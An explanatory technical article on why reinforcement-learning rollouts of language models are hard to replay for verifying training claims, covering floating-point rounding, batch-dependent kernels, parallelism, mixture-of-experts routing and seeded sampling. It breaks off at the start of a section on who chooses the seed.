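# Nondeterministic sampling and inference kernels as obstacles to replaying reinforcement-learning rollouts

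## What it means to replay a reinforcement-learning rollout

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model writes a response to a task, and the response receives a score. Training software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring responses more likely. A rollout is one such response, or a longer episode in which the model also calls tools and reads their results. The software records each rollout as a sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write.

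Replaying a rollout means running part of this computation again, perhaps on someone else's machines, and comparing the result with the record. The two often differ even when everyone is honest, because the programs that generate rollouts rarely produce the same output twice. How much this matters depends on which part one repeats and why.

### One training step

A step begins with a batch of prompts, which can be simple for mathematics or programming. *SynthRL* (2025) describes the common setup, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the developer needs only questions and correct answers, the model generates its own reasoning, and the reward depends on the final answer.

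The prompts go to an inference engine, a program such as vLLM or SGLang that generates text for many requests at once. At each position the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token it knows. The engine converts these logits z into probabilities,

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens u and the temperature T sets how adventurous the choice is. It then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and moves on to the next position. This phase, and not the weight update, takes up most of the wall-clock time, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training.

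Each rollout then receives a reward. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the model wrote programs in Dafny, a language whose tools can prove that a program meets its specification. It produced eight completions for each prompt, and the reward gave partial credit to a program that built but did not verify. The eight were then compared with one another. In the usual form of this group-relative method, a rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. With a pass-or-fail reward, if all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward signal. If one passes, it gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the other seven get about −0.4 each. So a change in a single rollout can determine whether the group's rewards affect the model's weights.

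The rollouts and their rewards now go to the trainer, which is normally separate software. The trainer runs the recorded tokens through the model again to get their probabilities, computes how each weight should change, and applies the change. Many methods multiply each token's contribution by an importance ratio, which is the probability that the model in training gives the token divided by the probability it had when the engine drew it. The ratio corrects for small differences between the model that wrote the text and the model that learns from it. *What Broke & Why* treats the match between those two models as a correctness condition that ordinary serving does not have. Someone training on the output cares about speed and cost, as a chatbot's operator does, but also needs to know that the fast engine has not shifted the model's probabilities.

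Finally the new weights go back to the engine, and the next step begins.

Some rollouts run far longer than others, and waiting for them leaves chips idle. The system in *RollVerify* (2026) stops generating once enough rollouts have finished, updates the weights, and later resumes the unfinished ones under the new weights, after cutting off any ending that the new model would have been too unlikely to write. One rollout may therefore contain tokens from several versions of the model, and replaying it requires knowing which version generated which tokens. Rollouts that use tools also contain text that the model did not generate. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains agents to analyse data, records a mask with each rollout that marks the model's tokens and leaves out the text that tools returned, so that the model learns only from its own output. If an episode ends without a submitted answer or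 without any successful tool call, the mask is zero throughout and the episode has no effect on the weights.

### Why someone would repeat part of a run

Suppose a developer (often called the prover or the provider in papers) claims that a particular training run produced a particular model, and an outside verifier wants to check this. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original and still wouldn't settle the question. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) points out that two honest runs from different random starting weights end at different, equally valid models. However, repeating just a few updates from the same starting weights and with the same data gives the same result except for rounding.

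*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) built the original scheme on this fact, for use in ownership disputes and outsourced training. The developer saves a checkpoint of the weights every k steps and logs which data went into each batch, a signature of that data, and the training settings. The verifier loads one checkpoint, performs the next k updates, and measures the distance between the result and the developer's next checkpoint. The segment passes if the distance is at most a tolerance δ. Rounding differences can grow for only k steps, because the verifier starts each segment from the developer's own checkpoint.

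For the check to work, δ must exceed the error of an honest reproduction and stay far below the distance between separate runs of the same procedure with different randomness (*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, 2022). Jia and colleagues had the verifier check the largest updates in each pass through the data, reasoning that honest updates tend to be small and that a forger's shortcuts would produce large ones. Nguyen and colleagues report that later researchers built logs that pass this check with less computation than honest training. Nguyen and colleagues' own version picks segments at random, using randomness generated only after the developer has committed to the checkpoints. They tested it on networks of 100,000 to 500,000 weights, far smaller than any language model.

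Much of the current interest in replay comes from people who want rival states to be able to check one another's AI projects. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set two requirements for declarations of AI work. Faithfulness means that running the declared work produces the declared results, and uniqueness means that there is no feasible way to produce such a declaration without doing the work. To check faithfulness, they propose re-running random samples, either of training between two neighbouring checkpoints or of inference on some of the prompts. A reinforcement-learning step includes both training and inference. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think partial re-running can verify practically every property of a training run, including its data and architecture, provided the developer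 hands over the full transcript in a data centre that both sides trust.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a more recent design that tries to avoid the need for computer chips that both sides trust. Small devices attached to a data centre's network cables would compute hashes of all the traffic. A hash is a short string that in practice only one piece of data will produce. The verifier would receive only the hashes. It would later pick some at random, and the developer would have to bring the original data into an isolated facility, where machines would repeat the computation.

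A matching hash shows only that nobody has altered the record, not that the recorded computation was the right one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a scheme for auditing fine-tuning and inference, therefore pairs its hash check with a numerical comparison that allows for rounding. In the design that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) present in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a developer whose data do not match the hash fails outright. If the data match but the repeated computation gives a different output, the developer may have misreported the conditions, the equipment may have malfunctioned, or the work may not have been what the developer said it was. If honest runs routinely fail to match, the verifier learns very little from a mismatch, and a dishonest developer can blame it on nondeterminism. Cankaya and colleagues specify the hashing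 devices in detail but leave precise replay to a later stage and warn that it is hard.

### When the model writes its own training data

In ordinary training, the data exist before the run starts, so the developer can commit to the dataset beforehand and the two sides can agree on a verifiably random order for it. Baker and colleagues consider this random order a powerful defence because it breaks any attack that depends on a carefully arranged sequence of examples.

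A developer can't commit to rollout data in advance or shuffle them in with the rest, because the weights at step 1,000 generate the data for step 1,000, and those weights don't exist until step 999 is over. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their random-order constraint fails here and suggest that a verifier might instead check where the data came from. For synthetic data in general, one of their options is for the developer to hand over the program that generated the data. For a rollout, that program is the inference engine running a particular set of weights, so the check requires running inference again. Jia and colleagues deliberately left inference out of their scheme, reasoning that it takes much less compute than training and that other methods already covered it. In reinforcement learning, however, inference is most of the computation, and its output feeds directly into the next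 update.

A verifier who holds the record of a rollout can do three different things with it.

**Regeneration** means producing the rollout again. The verifier runs the model with the same prompt, the weights used at the time, the sampling settings and the seed (the number that fixes the sequence of random draws), then compares the new tokens with the recorded ones. A complete match is strong evidence that these weights and this seed produced the recorded text. But each token becomes part of the input for every later one, so if a rounding difference changes a single close choice between tokens, the rest of the response may differ completely from the record, and an honest developer appears to have failed. If the rollout used tools, they must also return the same results as before, or the verifier must supply the recorded results and check those some other way.

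In **re-scoring**, the verifier feeds the recorded text through the model and checks whether each token is a plausible choice given the recorded tokens before it. Machine-learning papers call this teacher forcing. A small numerical difference at one position cannot change the tokens the model sees at later positions, because those tokens come from the record. Re-scoring is also faster than regeneration, because the model can process many recorded tokens at once instead of generating them one at a time. However, the verifier must now compare probabilities and decide how large a difference to accept. A plausible text is also not necessarily the one the run would have produced. A developer could generate a hundred genuine responses to a prompt and keep the eight that suit some undeclared purpose, and all eight would pass. Fixing the seed beforehand prevents most of this selection, if the check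 uses the seed.

**Update-only checking** takes the rollouts as given, so the verifier doesn't have to repeat the sampling. The verifier loads the weights from before the step, feeds in the recorded tokens, masks and rewards, performs the update, and compares the resulting weights with the developer's. This is proof-of-learning with rollouts in place of a dataset.

An update-only check shows that the recorded data would have moved the weights from their starting values to their final ones, but not that the model wrote the data. The developer could have taken the responses from a different, undeclared model, or had people write them to teach something the declaration does not mention, and the check would still pass. It also cannot detect discarded rollouts. It does not verify the rewards unless the verifier reruns the scoring program, nor does it verify the engine's recorded probabilities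 where the importance ratio uses them. The check is still useful because it ties the final weights to a specific body of text that a verifier can read, but on its own it supports only the claim that the model was trained on documents of unknown origin, not that it was trained by reinforcement learning.

### Three meanings of "reproducible"

Engineers use "deterministic" for several different properties of an inference engine, and an engine can have one without the others.

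Run-to-run determinism means that a program produces bitwise identical output every time it receives the same full input, including every other request in the batch. Inference engines meet this standard more often than their reputation suggests. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran the widely used packages vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers without switching on any determinism settings. Repeated runs produced bitwise identical output as long as the chip model, software, number format of the weights, batch size and division of work among chips stayed fixed. The exceptions were some compressed models, and Cankaya traced them to particular kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on the chip.

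Batch invariance means that a request's output does not depend on how many or which other requests the engine processes alongside it. The same experiments show that run-to-run determinism does not guarantee this. When Cankaya held one request constant and added others to its batch, the numbers for that request generally changed, although the text of the added requests never made a difference. Users do not see the batch, whose size varies with traffic, so a deterministic program can look random to them. A verifier who regenerates a single rollout from a run on its own is performing a different computation from the original, unless the kernels are batch-invariant or the developer has recorded the batch sizes.

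A further requirement is that results be identical across hardware or software versions. Cankaya found that separate cards of the same chip model agreed exactly, but major updates to the kernel libraries shifted the model's internal values by 1 to 5%. Baker and colleagues name the choice of hardware and the hardware's random behaviour as what makes an honest program hard to replicate, and judge that the randomness can be controlled in inference with little overhead. They may well be right, but a verifier who dealt with both could still fail to regenerate a rollout, because batch size can also change the results.

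Some schemes work only if different machines get the same answer. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) have a client give the same job to several untrusted companies, and guarantee the right result if at least one of them is honest. If two honest companies got different answers because their chips differ, the client would see a dispute even though neither had cheated. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, address the same problem for training, and suggest that their method may also work for repeated text generation. Both groups require the honest parties to control how they compute. Cankaya instead leaves the developer's computation unchanged and has the verifier imitate it, using a program on an ordinary processor that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA chip models bit for bit.

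## Why the same request produces different numbers

### Rounding and the order of addition

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so it can hold only certain values and must round the result of most additions to one of them. The 16-bit format FP16 uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the mantissa, which holds the significant digits. Its largest finite value is 65,504, and the values it can hold near that limit are 32 apart.

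Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, work through three FP16 numbers: a = 65504, b = −65504 and c = 1. Adding a and b first gives

(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1.

Adding b and c first should give −65503, but FP16 has no such value. The nearest one is −65504, so the 1 vanishes and

a + (b + c) = 65504 − 65504 = 0.

Floating-point addition is not associative, so the grouping of the terms can affect the result. Swapping the two terms of a single addition does not change it, since a + b always equals b + a.

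The order of addition also matters for less extreme numbers. Language models commonly run in BF16, another 16-bit format, which has only seven mantissa bits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum is just large enough to round the total up from 1 to the next BF16 value, about 1.008. If each small number is added to 1 separately, rounding removes it both times and the total stays at 1. FP32, a 32-bit format with 23 mantissa bits, gives the same answer in both orders.

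A neural network's computation consists largely of long sums. Each number a matrix multiplication produces is a sum of products, often thousands of them. Attention, the operation by which a token draws on earlier tokens, takes weighted sums over the whole context, and normalization layers sum over all the features of a token. Kernels usually keep the running total in FP32 and round to BF16 only when they write the result to memory, which reduces the differences caused by the order of addition but does not remove them. If two orders give totals on either side of a rounding boundary, the stored results differ by a full BF16 step, and the next layer starts from different inputs.

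### Atomic additions

A program that always added the same numbers in the same order would always round the same way, so rounding alone doesn't explain why results vary. A GPU, the usual accelerator chip, runs thousands of threads at once, and they finish in an unpredictable order. According to the popular explanation, the chip adds their results as they arrive, so the order of addition can vary. Yuan and colleagues write this as a sum of v₁ to vₙ over a permutation of those values, with thread scheduling determining the permutation.

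The same program can produce different bits from the same data, but this requires an atomic addition, an instruction that adds a number to a place in memory without letting another thread interfere halfway. When many threads add to the same place, the instruction guarantees that no contribution gets lost, but it doesn't fix their order, which can change the result. The order depends on which threads are waiting for memory, what the caches hold, and even whether the chip has slowed down because it is hot.

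Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, corrected the popular account in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). A normal forward pass, the computation that turns tokens into logits, contains no atomic additions and gives the same result each time it runs on the same batch. But its kernels add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and batch size depends on the server's load.

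Later work largely agrees. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) states that forward-pass kernels use no atomic reductions, while *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) calls such reductions uncommon.

In Cankaya's experiments, the only models whose repeated runs differed under fixed conditions had quantized weights, which are compressed to small integers and must be converted back to ordinary numbers by a kernel during inference. Tests on one of these models, Qwen 3 8B, made it possible to isolate the cause. The model gave identical results every time when compressed with a method called AWQ, and also when compressed with another method, GPTQ, as long as vLLM used its Marlin kernel. With Marlin switched off, vLLM fell back on the exllama kernel, whose source code contains atomic additions, and repeated runs diverged. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a large mixture-of-experts model,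 also varied between runs, which Cankaya traced to the step that de-quantizes its 4-bit weights.

Inference can be truly random, but a developer can usually avoid this by choosing another kernel. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, attributes nondeterminism in training typically to an unfixed order of accumulation, often because of atomic additions. In the backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, many threads add to the same total. Cankaya found atomic additions on some code paths in the backward pass of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, along with an option that forces a fixed order. A verifier who checks only the weight update therefore avoids the problems of sampling, but may face true randomness that is mostly absent from generation, unless the developer trained with the deterministic option on.

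### How the batch changes the order

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates batch dependence with a kernel that adds the four numbers in a row, a, b, c and d, on a chip with two processors. If the batch holds only this row, one processor would sit idle unless the row were split, so the kernel splits it and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch holds four rows, each processor can take complete rows, so the kernel adds from left to right and computes ((a + b) + c) + d. In FP16, the row 65504, 1, −65504, 1 therefore sums to 0 when it is alone in the batch and to 1 when the batch holds four rows, while the true sum is 2.

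In matrix multiplication, this technique is called split-K. The inputs form a table with M rows, one for each token being processed, and K columns. Multiplying it by a K × N table of weights gives M × N outputs, each a sum of K products. The kernel divides the outputs into tiles and assigns the tiles to the chip's processors, of which an H100 has 132. In decode, each active request contributes one new token, so M is the number of active requests. When M is small, there may be too few tiles to keep every processor busy. The kernel can then divide the K products into several stretches, sum each on a different processor, and add the partial sums at the end. With K = 4,096 and four stretches, it adds four subtotals of 1,024 products each, whereas an unsplit kernel would keep one running total over all 4,096. The software library chooses whether to split, and into how many stretches, based on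 the shape of the tables, so adding one request can change that choice for every request in the batch.

Researchers describe the last step of split-K differently, which partly explains why the popular account persists. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, use "classic" for the version in which processors add their partial sums atomically, so the order depends on which processor finishes first. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, also describe an order that varies with thread scheduling. But a kernel can also store the partial sums and add them in a fixed order, which makes it deterministic for any given shape. Cankaya got identical results from repeated runs, which suggests that the standard libraries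 used a fixed order, or did not split at all, in the cases tested. Either way, the result can change with the batch. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, NVIDIA's standard matrix multiplication library, cuBLAS, cannot achieve batch invariance.

Attention has its own version of the problem. To generate a token, the model computes a score sᵢ for every earlier position i and takes a weighted average of the vectors vᵢ stored there:

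output = Σ exp(sᵢ) vᵢ / Σ exp(sᵢ).

The engine stores these vectors, and the ones it needs for the scores, in the key-value cache. When few requests are active, the kernel splits the stored context into pieces and assigns them to different processors. To avoid overflow, each processor subtracts the largest score in its piece before taking exponentials, so the kernel must rescale the partial results to a common maximum before adding them. Changing the number of pieces therefore changes how the sums are grouped and which factors multiply them, and each addition or multiplication can introduce rounding error.

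The rule for choosing the number of pieces can be quite crude. One attention kernel, whose code Bao and colleagues print, divides a target number of work units by eight times the batch size. With long contexts, this formula splits a single request into 64 pieces, the maximum. Each request gets 9 pieces in a batch of eight and 3 in a batch of 32. The target depends on the average length of the stored contexts, so a long request can change the result for a short one in the same batch, even if the number of requests stays the same. A verifier who knew only the batch size could not reproduce the kernel's output.

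The kernels in this study came from AI agents, which developers increasingly use to write fast GPU code. Bao and colleagues confirmed batch-dependent results in 19 of 83 published kernels for which batching was meaningful. The usual benchmarks wouldn't reveal this, because they test only a kernel's speed and whether its output is close enough to a reference.

A request's position in the batch matters much less than the batch's shape. Gond and colleagues list standard matrix multiplication and normalization as position-invariant: a request gets the same result in any slot if the total size is fixed. Zhao and colleagues find the same for those operations, but not for attention that splits the context. This fits Cankaya's finding that the text of neighbouring requests made no difference.

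In reinforcement learning, the load on the server comes from the run itself. If the engine starts a step with a full batch, the batch shrinks as shorter rollouts finish, unless the engine refills the empty slots. A long rollout may pass through dozens of batch sizes, and a verifier would face this problem even on a server with no other traffic.

Different batch sizes sometimes give identical results. In decode, Cankaya occasionally found that going from, say, four requests to five didn't change the first request's numbers, presumably because the library added in the same order for both. These matches became rarer as the context grew. In prefill, they became more common with longer prompts. The number of rows in prefill is the batch size times the prompt length, so a long prompt keeps all the processors busy by itself and the choice of kernel becomes stable. Above roughly 4,000 tokens, batch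 size no longer affected prefill results. Such matches depend on how a particular library picks its kernels, so a verifier can't count on them after an update.

### Prefill, decode and reused context

An engine can vary its work on a request in ways other than batching. It may cut a long prompt into chunks and process them in separate passes. It may also reuse stored keys and values from an earlier request that began with the same text. This probably happens often in reinforcement learning, where the same prompt goes out many times. The same token can also pass through the model in decode, when the engine generates it, or in prefill, when someone feeds it back in later.

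In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how often these choices change the logits. They ran two small models in BF16 on a single H200, using the default modes of vLLM and SGLang, and changed one thing at a time. They counted two results as a match only if the logits for every token in the vocabulary were identical in every bit.

| What changed | Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM | Llama 3.1 8B, SGLang | Gemma 3 4B, vLLM | Gemma 3 4B, SGLang |
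|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size and order | 177 of 296 matched | 156 of 296 | 70 of 296 | 81 of 296 |
| Size of prompt chunks | 49 of 90 | 50 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 42 of 90 |
| Prefill in place of decode | 53 of 384 | 59 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
| Reuse of stored context | 3 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

The prefill row matters most for re-scoring, because re-scoring uses prefill to process tokens that the engine generated in decode. With default kernels, the prefill and decode logits match exactly at about one position in seven for Llama and about one in eighty for Gemma, even on the same chip with the same software. A verifier who wants exact matches would have to decode the recorded tokens one by one or use different kernels.

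The test is strict, since a single differing bit among many thousands of scores counts as a failure. It measures how often the numbers differ, not by how much.

### Chips, libraries and parallelism

Changing the chip model changes the arithmetic as well as the order of operations. Badash and colleagues take the dot product of two FP16 vectors, (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001). The exact answer is 0.002. An NVIDIA A100 returns 0.0020 and an NVIDIA L40S returns 0.

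GPUs do most matrix multiplication in tensor cores, special units that add several products in one operation. They align the products with the largest one, cut off the bits that fall outside a fixed window, and add what remains, so a small product can disappear entirely next to a very large one. An A100 adds eight BF16 products and the running total at a time this way. NVIDIA does not document these internals, and Cooper and colleagues cite earlier studies that found differences between chip generations. The L40S and A100 example may have a further cause, however, because detailed tests by Badash and colleagues found the same structure of additions in both generations. Software could have arranged the work differently on the two chips.

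The same software can produce different numbers on different GPUs. Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix multiplications through cuBLAS in FP32 on an A100, an L40S and an H100. None of the seven gave identical results on all three. Where two chips disagreed, between 88% and 99% of the output numbers differed, though by at most about five millionths of the output's scale. When two chips did agree, cuBLAS had happened to pick the same kernel for both.

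Some software chooses kernels by autotuning instead of a fixed rule. It tries several configurations on the local machine and keeps the fastest. In the same study, an autotuning search over nine matrix shapes chose the same configuration on all three chips for only three of the shapes. Repeating the search on a single chip changed the choice for one shape, because two configurations were almost equally fast and measurement noise decided between them. Two honest installations with identical chips and software could therefore run different kernels, so the verifier needs to know the chosen configuration as well as the software version.

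Version numbers are a poor guide to how much has changed. Cankaya saw the 1 to 5% shift in a model's internal values between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, and the release notes for that period list changes to the set of available kernels. An A100 gave bit-identical results under versions 12.8 and 12.9, and the notes list no new kernels for that chip. Results also depend on the chip generation, because chips approximate functions such as exponentials and square roots using built-in tables that differ between generations.

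Large models also need several chips, and how the work is divided among them can affect the numbers. With pipeline parallelism, each chip holds different layers and passes its results to the next, so no sum is split between chips. Cankaya ran one model this way on one, two and four chips and got the same bits each time.

Tensor parallelism divides the layers themselves. Zhang and colleagues explain that it does so in two ways, only one of which changes the results. A column-parallel layer gives each chip some of the outputs, and each chip computes its sums in full. A row-parallel layer gives each chip a share of the inputs and the matching weights, so that with C chips the output is

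XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + X_C W_C.

Each chip computes one part of a sum, and the chips then exchange and add their parts in an operation called all-reduce. Going from two chips to four splits every sum into four parts instead of two, which changes the rounding even if each chip and the all-reduce are deterministic.

The effect on whole responses is large. Zhang and colleagues ran competition mathematics problems under twelve combinations of batch size and number of chips, with the random seed fixed. Qwen3-8B gave twelve different outputs for every problem in one of the two test sets. Kernels designed to calculate the same way at any batch size only lowered the average to about eight. With those kernels, batch size stopped affecting the output on one or two chips, but still affected it on more. This fits how floating-point addition works, because two partial results give the same sum in either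 order, while reordering three or more can change the sum. In the common ring version of all-reduce, different parts of the output go round the chips from different starting points, so the order of addition can depend on a number's position in the output.

### Number formats

A longer mantissa makes all of these differences smaller. Yuan and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer mathematics problems under twelve combinations of chip model, number of chips and batch size, always taking the most probable token. The model's responses differed across the twelve combinations on more than 90% of the problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. They also found that running everything in FP32 doubles memory use and inference time. Because the order of addition still varies in FP32, agreement is very likely but not guaranteed.

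Integer arithmetic does not guarantee that two kernels produce the same output, even though integer addition is exact in any order as long as the total fits. In one common setup, INT8, weights and inputs are 8-bit integers and the running total is a 32-bit integer. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, calculates that the total cannot overflow in sums of up to 132,104 products, far longer than those in the models tested. When Chen swapped one INT8 kernel for another and kept everything else fixed, the two agreed on no generated sequence, although each was perfectly reproducible by itself.

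The difference arises after the sum, when each kernel multiplies the integer total by two scale factors, one for the inputs and one for the weights, and rounds the result to BF16. The two kernels do this in slightly different ways, so their rounding differs. In the smallest model, the outputs of individual layers matched for only 8 of 196 layers. Chen confirmed the cause by restricting the scale factors to powers of two, which made all 196 layers match. Multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent, so it normally involves no rounding.

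### Mixture-of-experts models

In the models discussed so far, a small change in a layer's input usually produces a small change in its output, but in a mixture-of-experts model it can produce a large one. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores the available sub-networks, or experts, and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied for the last place, a rounding difference can decide which one gets the token. The layer's output then comes partly from different weights, and it may change by far more than the rounding difference.

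In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), Ma, Zhang and colleagues measured how often inference and training software route the same token to different experts. They used SGLang to generate answers to 2,048 mathematics problems, about 20 million tokens in all, then ran the answers through the training software Megatron with the same weights. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two programs' token probabilities was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for a dense model, which has no experts. Tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model.

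When the researchers made Megatron use the experts that SGLang had chosen, the divergence fell by half, almost to the level of the dense model. This indicates that routing is a cause, which the comparison between the two models could not show alone because they also differ in other ways. The figures compare two quite different programs, so a verifier who replays a rollout with the developer's own engine should see fewer changes of expert.

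The router amplifies existing differences but does not create randomness. Cankaya ran several mixture-of-experts models, split across chips by tensor parallelism, with contexts of around 120,000 tokens, and repeated runs matched bit for bit. Other requests can interfere more directly in some models. *DiFR* (2025), which presents a method for checking inference, notes that these models limit how many tokens an expert may take at once. The expert that processes a token can then depend on what else is in the batch, so a verifier would need the other requests themselves, not just their number.

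### How large each cause is

Cankaya roughly ranks these causes by the size of the numerical difference they produce. The number format, including the type of quantization, has the largest effect, followed by the attention implementation and then the chip model. Prefill versus decode, batch size and the degree of tensor parallelism come last. The effects are roughly additive. While building a program that imitates the chips' arithmetic, Cankaya found that each corrected mismatch reduced the remaining error.

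The ranking is informal, and the order could well differ for a particular model or library, but it suggests where a verifier should look first. A replay with the wrong attention library will probably differ more from the record than one with the wrong batch size. When a response is regenerated, though, even the lowest-ranked causes are large enough to change the text. Zhang and colleagues got different responses by changing only the batch size and the number of chips.

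A mismatch may also come from a change in the prompt rather than from arithmetic. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard prompt template of Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the model received different text on different chips, and up to 37.6% of prompts falsely appeared to show a hardware effect. They fixed the date for all the results they report.

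## What a random seed fixes, and how one changed token spreads

Two engines that compute identical logits can still generate different responses, because engines normally sample each token at random. Reinforcement learning depends on this randomness, because eight identical rollouts would all have an advantage of zero. Training therefore can't rely on greedy decoding (temperature 0), which always picks the most probable token. A verifier who regenerates a rollout has to reproduce the random draws as well as the logits.

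The random draws are the easier part to replay. They come from a pseudorandom generator, a fixed calculation that turns a seed into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. Replaying them depends on how the engine assigns those numbers to requests and on who picked the seed.

### From logits to a token

If the developer has set a penalty for repeated tokens, vLLM first lowers the logits of tokens already in the text. It then divides the logits by the temperature, removes unlikely tokens, and draws one of the rest. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, that token is 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 1, and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5.

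Two filters remove unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k tokens with the highest logits. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both set the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, so the engine can never pick them. The reference settings in *DiFR* were k = 50, p = 0.95 and T = 1. A verifier has to apply the temperature and the filters in the engine's order, because a lower temperature concentrates the probability on fewer tokens and so changes which ones top-p keeps. The algorithm printed in *DiFR* filters before applying the temperature. At T = 1 this makes no difference, but at T = 0.6 it would sometimes keep tokens that vLLM removes.

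Most modern engines make the draw itself by Gumbel-max sampling, which runs efficiently on GPUs. For each remaining token i, the engine takes a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1, converts it to

gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ),

and picks the token with the highest score ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the logit. The numbers gᵢ follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, hence the name.

This rule gives each token the right probability, which is easier to see in an equivalent form that Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024) use in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*. They pick the token with the smallest value of −ln(uᵢ)/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the token's probability. Each value behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate pᵢ. The chance that a given event comes first is its share of the total rate, which here is pᵢ.

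The main alternative to Gumbel-max sampling is inverse-transform sampling, which Hugging Face Transformers uses. The engine divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one per token in a fixed order, each as long as that token's probability. It then draws a random number from the interval and picks the token whose segment contains it. This takes one random number per position, whereas Gumbel-max takes one for every token in the vocabulary at each position. A verifier has to know which method the engine used, because the same seed will generally give different tokens under the two.

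### One seed for each request

A seed is useful for replay if it determines the noise for one request regardless of what else the engine is processing. By default, engines often don't work this way. In vLLM's standard sampler, all requests without their own seeds share one generator, which fills a table with random numbers, with one row per request and one column per vocabulary token. The noise a rollout receives depends on its row, the size of the table and how many numbers the generator has already produced. A verifier who knew the generator's seed would still have to reconstruct the server's whole schedule to know which numbers each rollout received.

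If a request has its own seed, vLLM gives it a separate generator and overwrites its row with noise from that generator. According to a comment in the code, this can be slow because the engine handles such requests one at a time.

Giving each request its own seed does not always make its samples reproducible. FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels that vLLM can use for faster sampling, accepts a different seed for each row of a batch. But the random stream also depends on the row number, so the same request with the same seed can get a different token in a different row. Earlier versions used the first seed in the list for every row. Fixing this changed the samples some programs get from the same seeds, so the verifier also needs to know the library's version.

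If any request in a batch has its own seed, vLLM uses its standard sampler instead of FlashInfer for the whole batch. The two samplers draw from the same probabilities but do not pick the same tokens. This difference is acceptable for a chatbot, but verifying a rollout requires knowing which sampler ran.

A cleaner solution is to compute the noise directly from the request's seed and the token's position. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes how SGLang's developers replaced PyTorch's usual sampling function, whose results change with the batch, with one that generates Gumbel noise from a seeded hash. vLLM's *Model Runner V2*, which introduces a newer core for that engine, describes a sampling kernel that also keeps no generator state. The kernel's code combines the request's seed with the position to get a new seed, then combines that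 with each token's vocabulary index to get the noise.

The request's row then has no effect on its noise. A verifier who re-scores a rollout can also compute the noise for position 5,000 directly, without running a generator through the previous 4,999 positions. If the engine pauses a rollout and resumes it under new weights, the noise is the same as it would have been without the interruption.

The verifier should copy the sampler's code, not only its formula. The vLLM kernel adds 10⁻²⁰ inside each logarithm to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and it computes the noise in 64 bits before rounding it to 32. According to a comment in the code, two places that divide by the temperature must round the same way. These details are not hard to reproduce because the core of a sampler is typically only a few dozen lines long, according to *DiFR*.

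Speculative decoding makes rollouts depend on a second, smaller model as well. This draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, which saves time. In the standard method, the large model accepts a proposed token x with probability min(1, p(x)/d(x)), where p is its own probability for x and d is the draft model's. If it rejects x, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave less probability than the large model did. The output follows the large model's probabilities exactly, but the draft model affects which token a given seed produces. Updating the draft model during a run therefore changes the rollouts, even with the same seeds and the same large model.

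Daliri and colleagues remove this dependence by sampling from both models with the same Gumbel noise. The large model outputs the token it would have produced alone, and the draft model saves time whenever it predicts that token. In their language-generation experiment, the predictions were right nearly as often as in the standard method. A verifier could then ignore the draft model, at least as far as the noise is concerned.

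### Who chooses the seed

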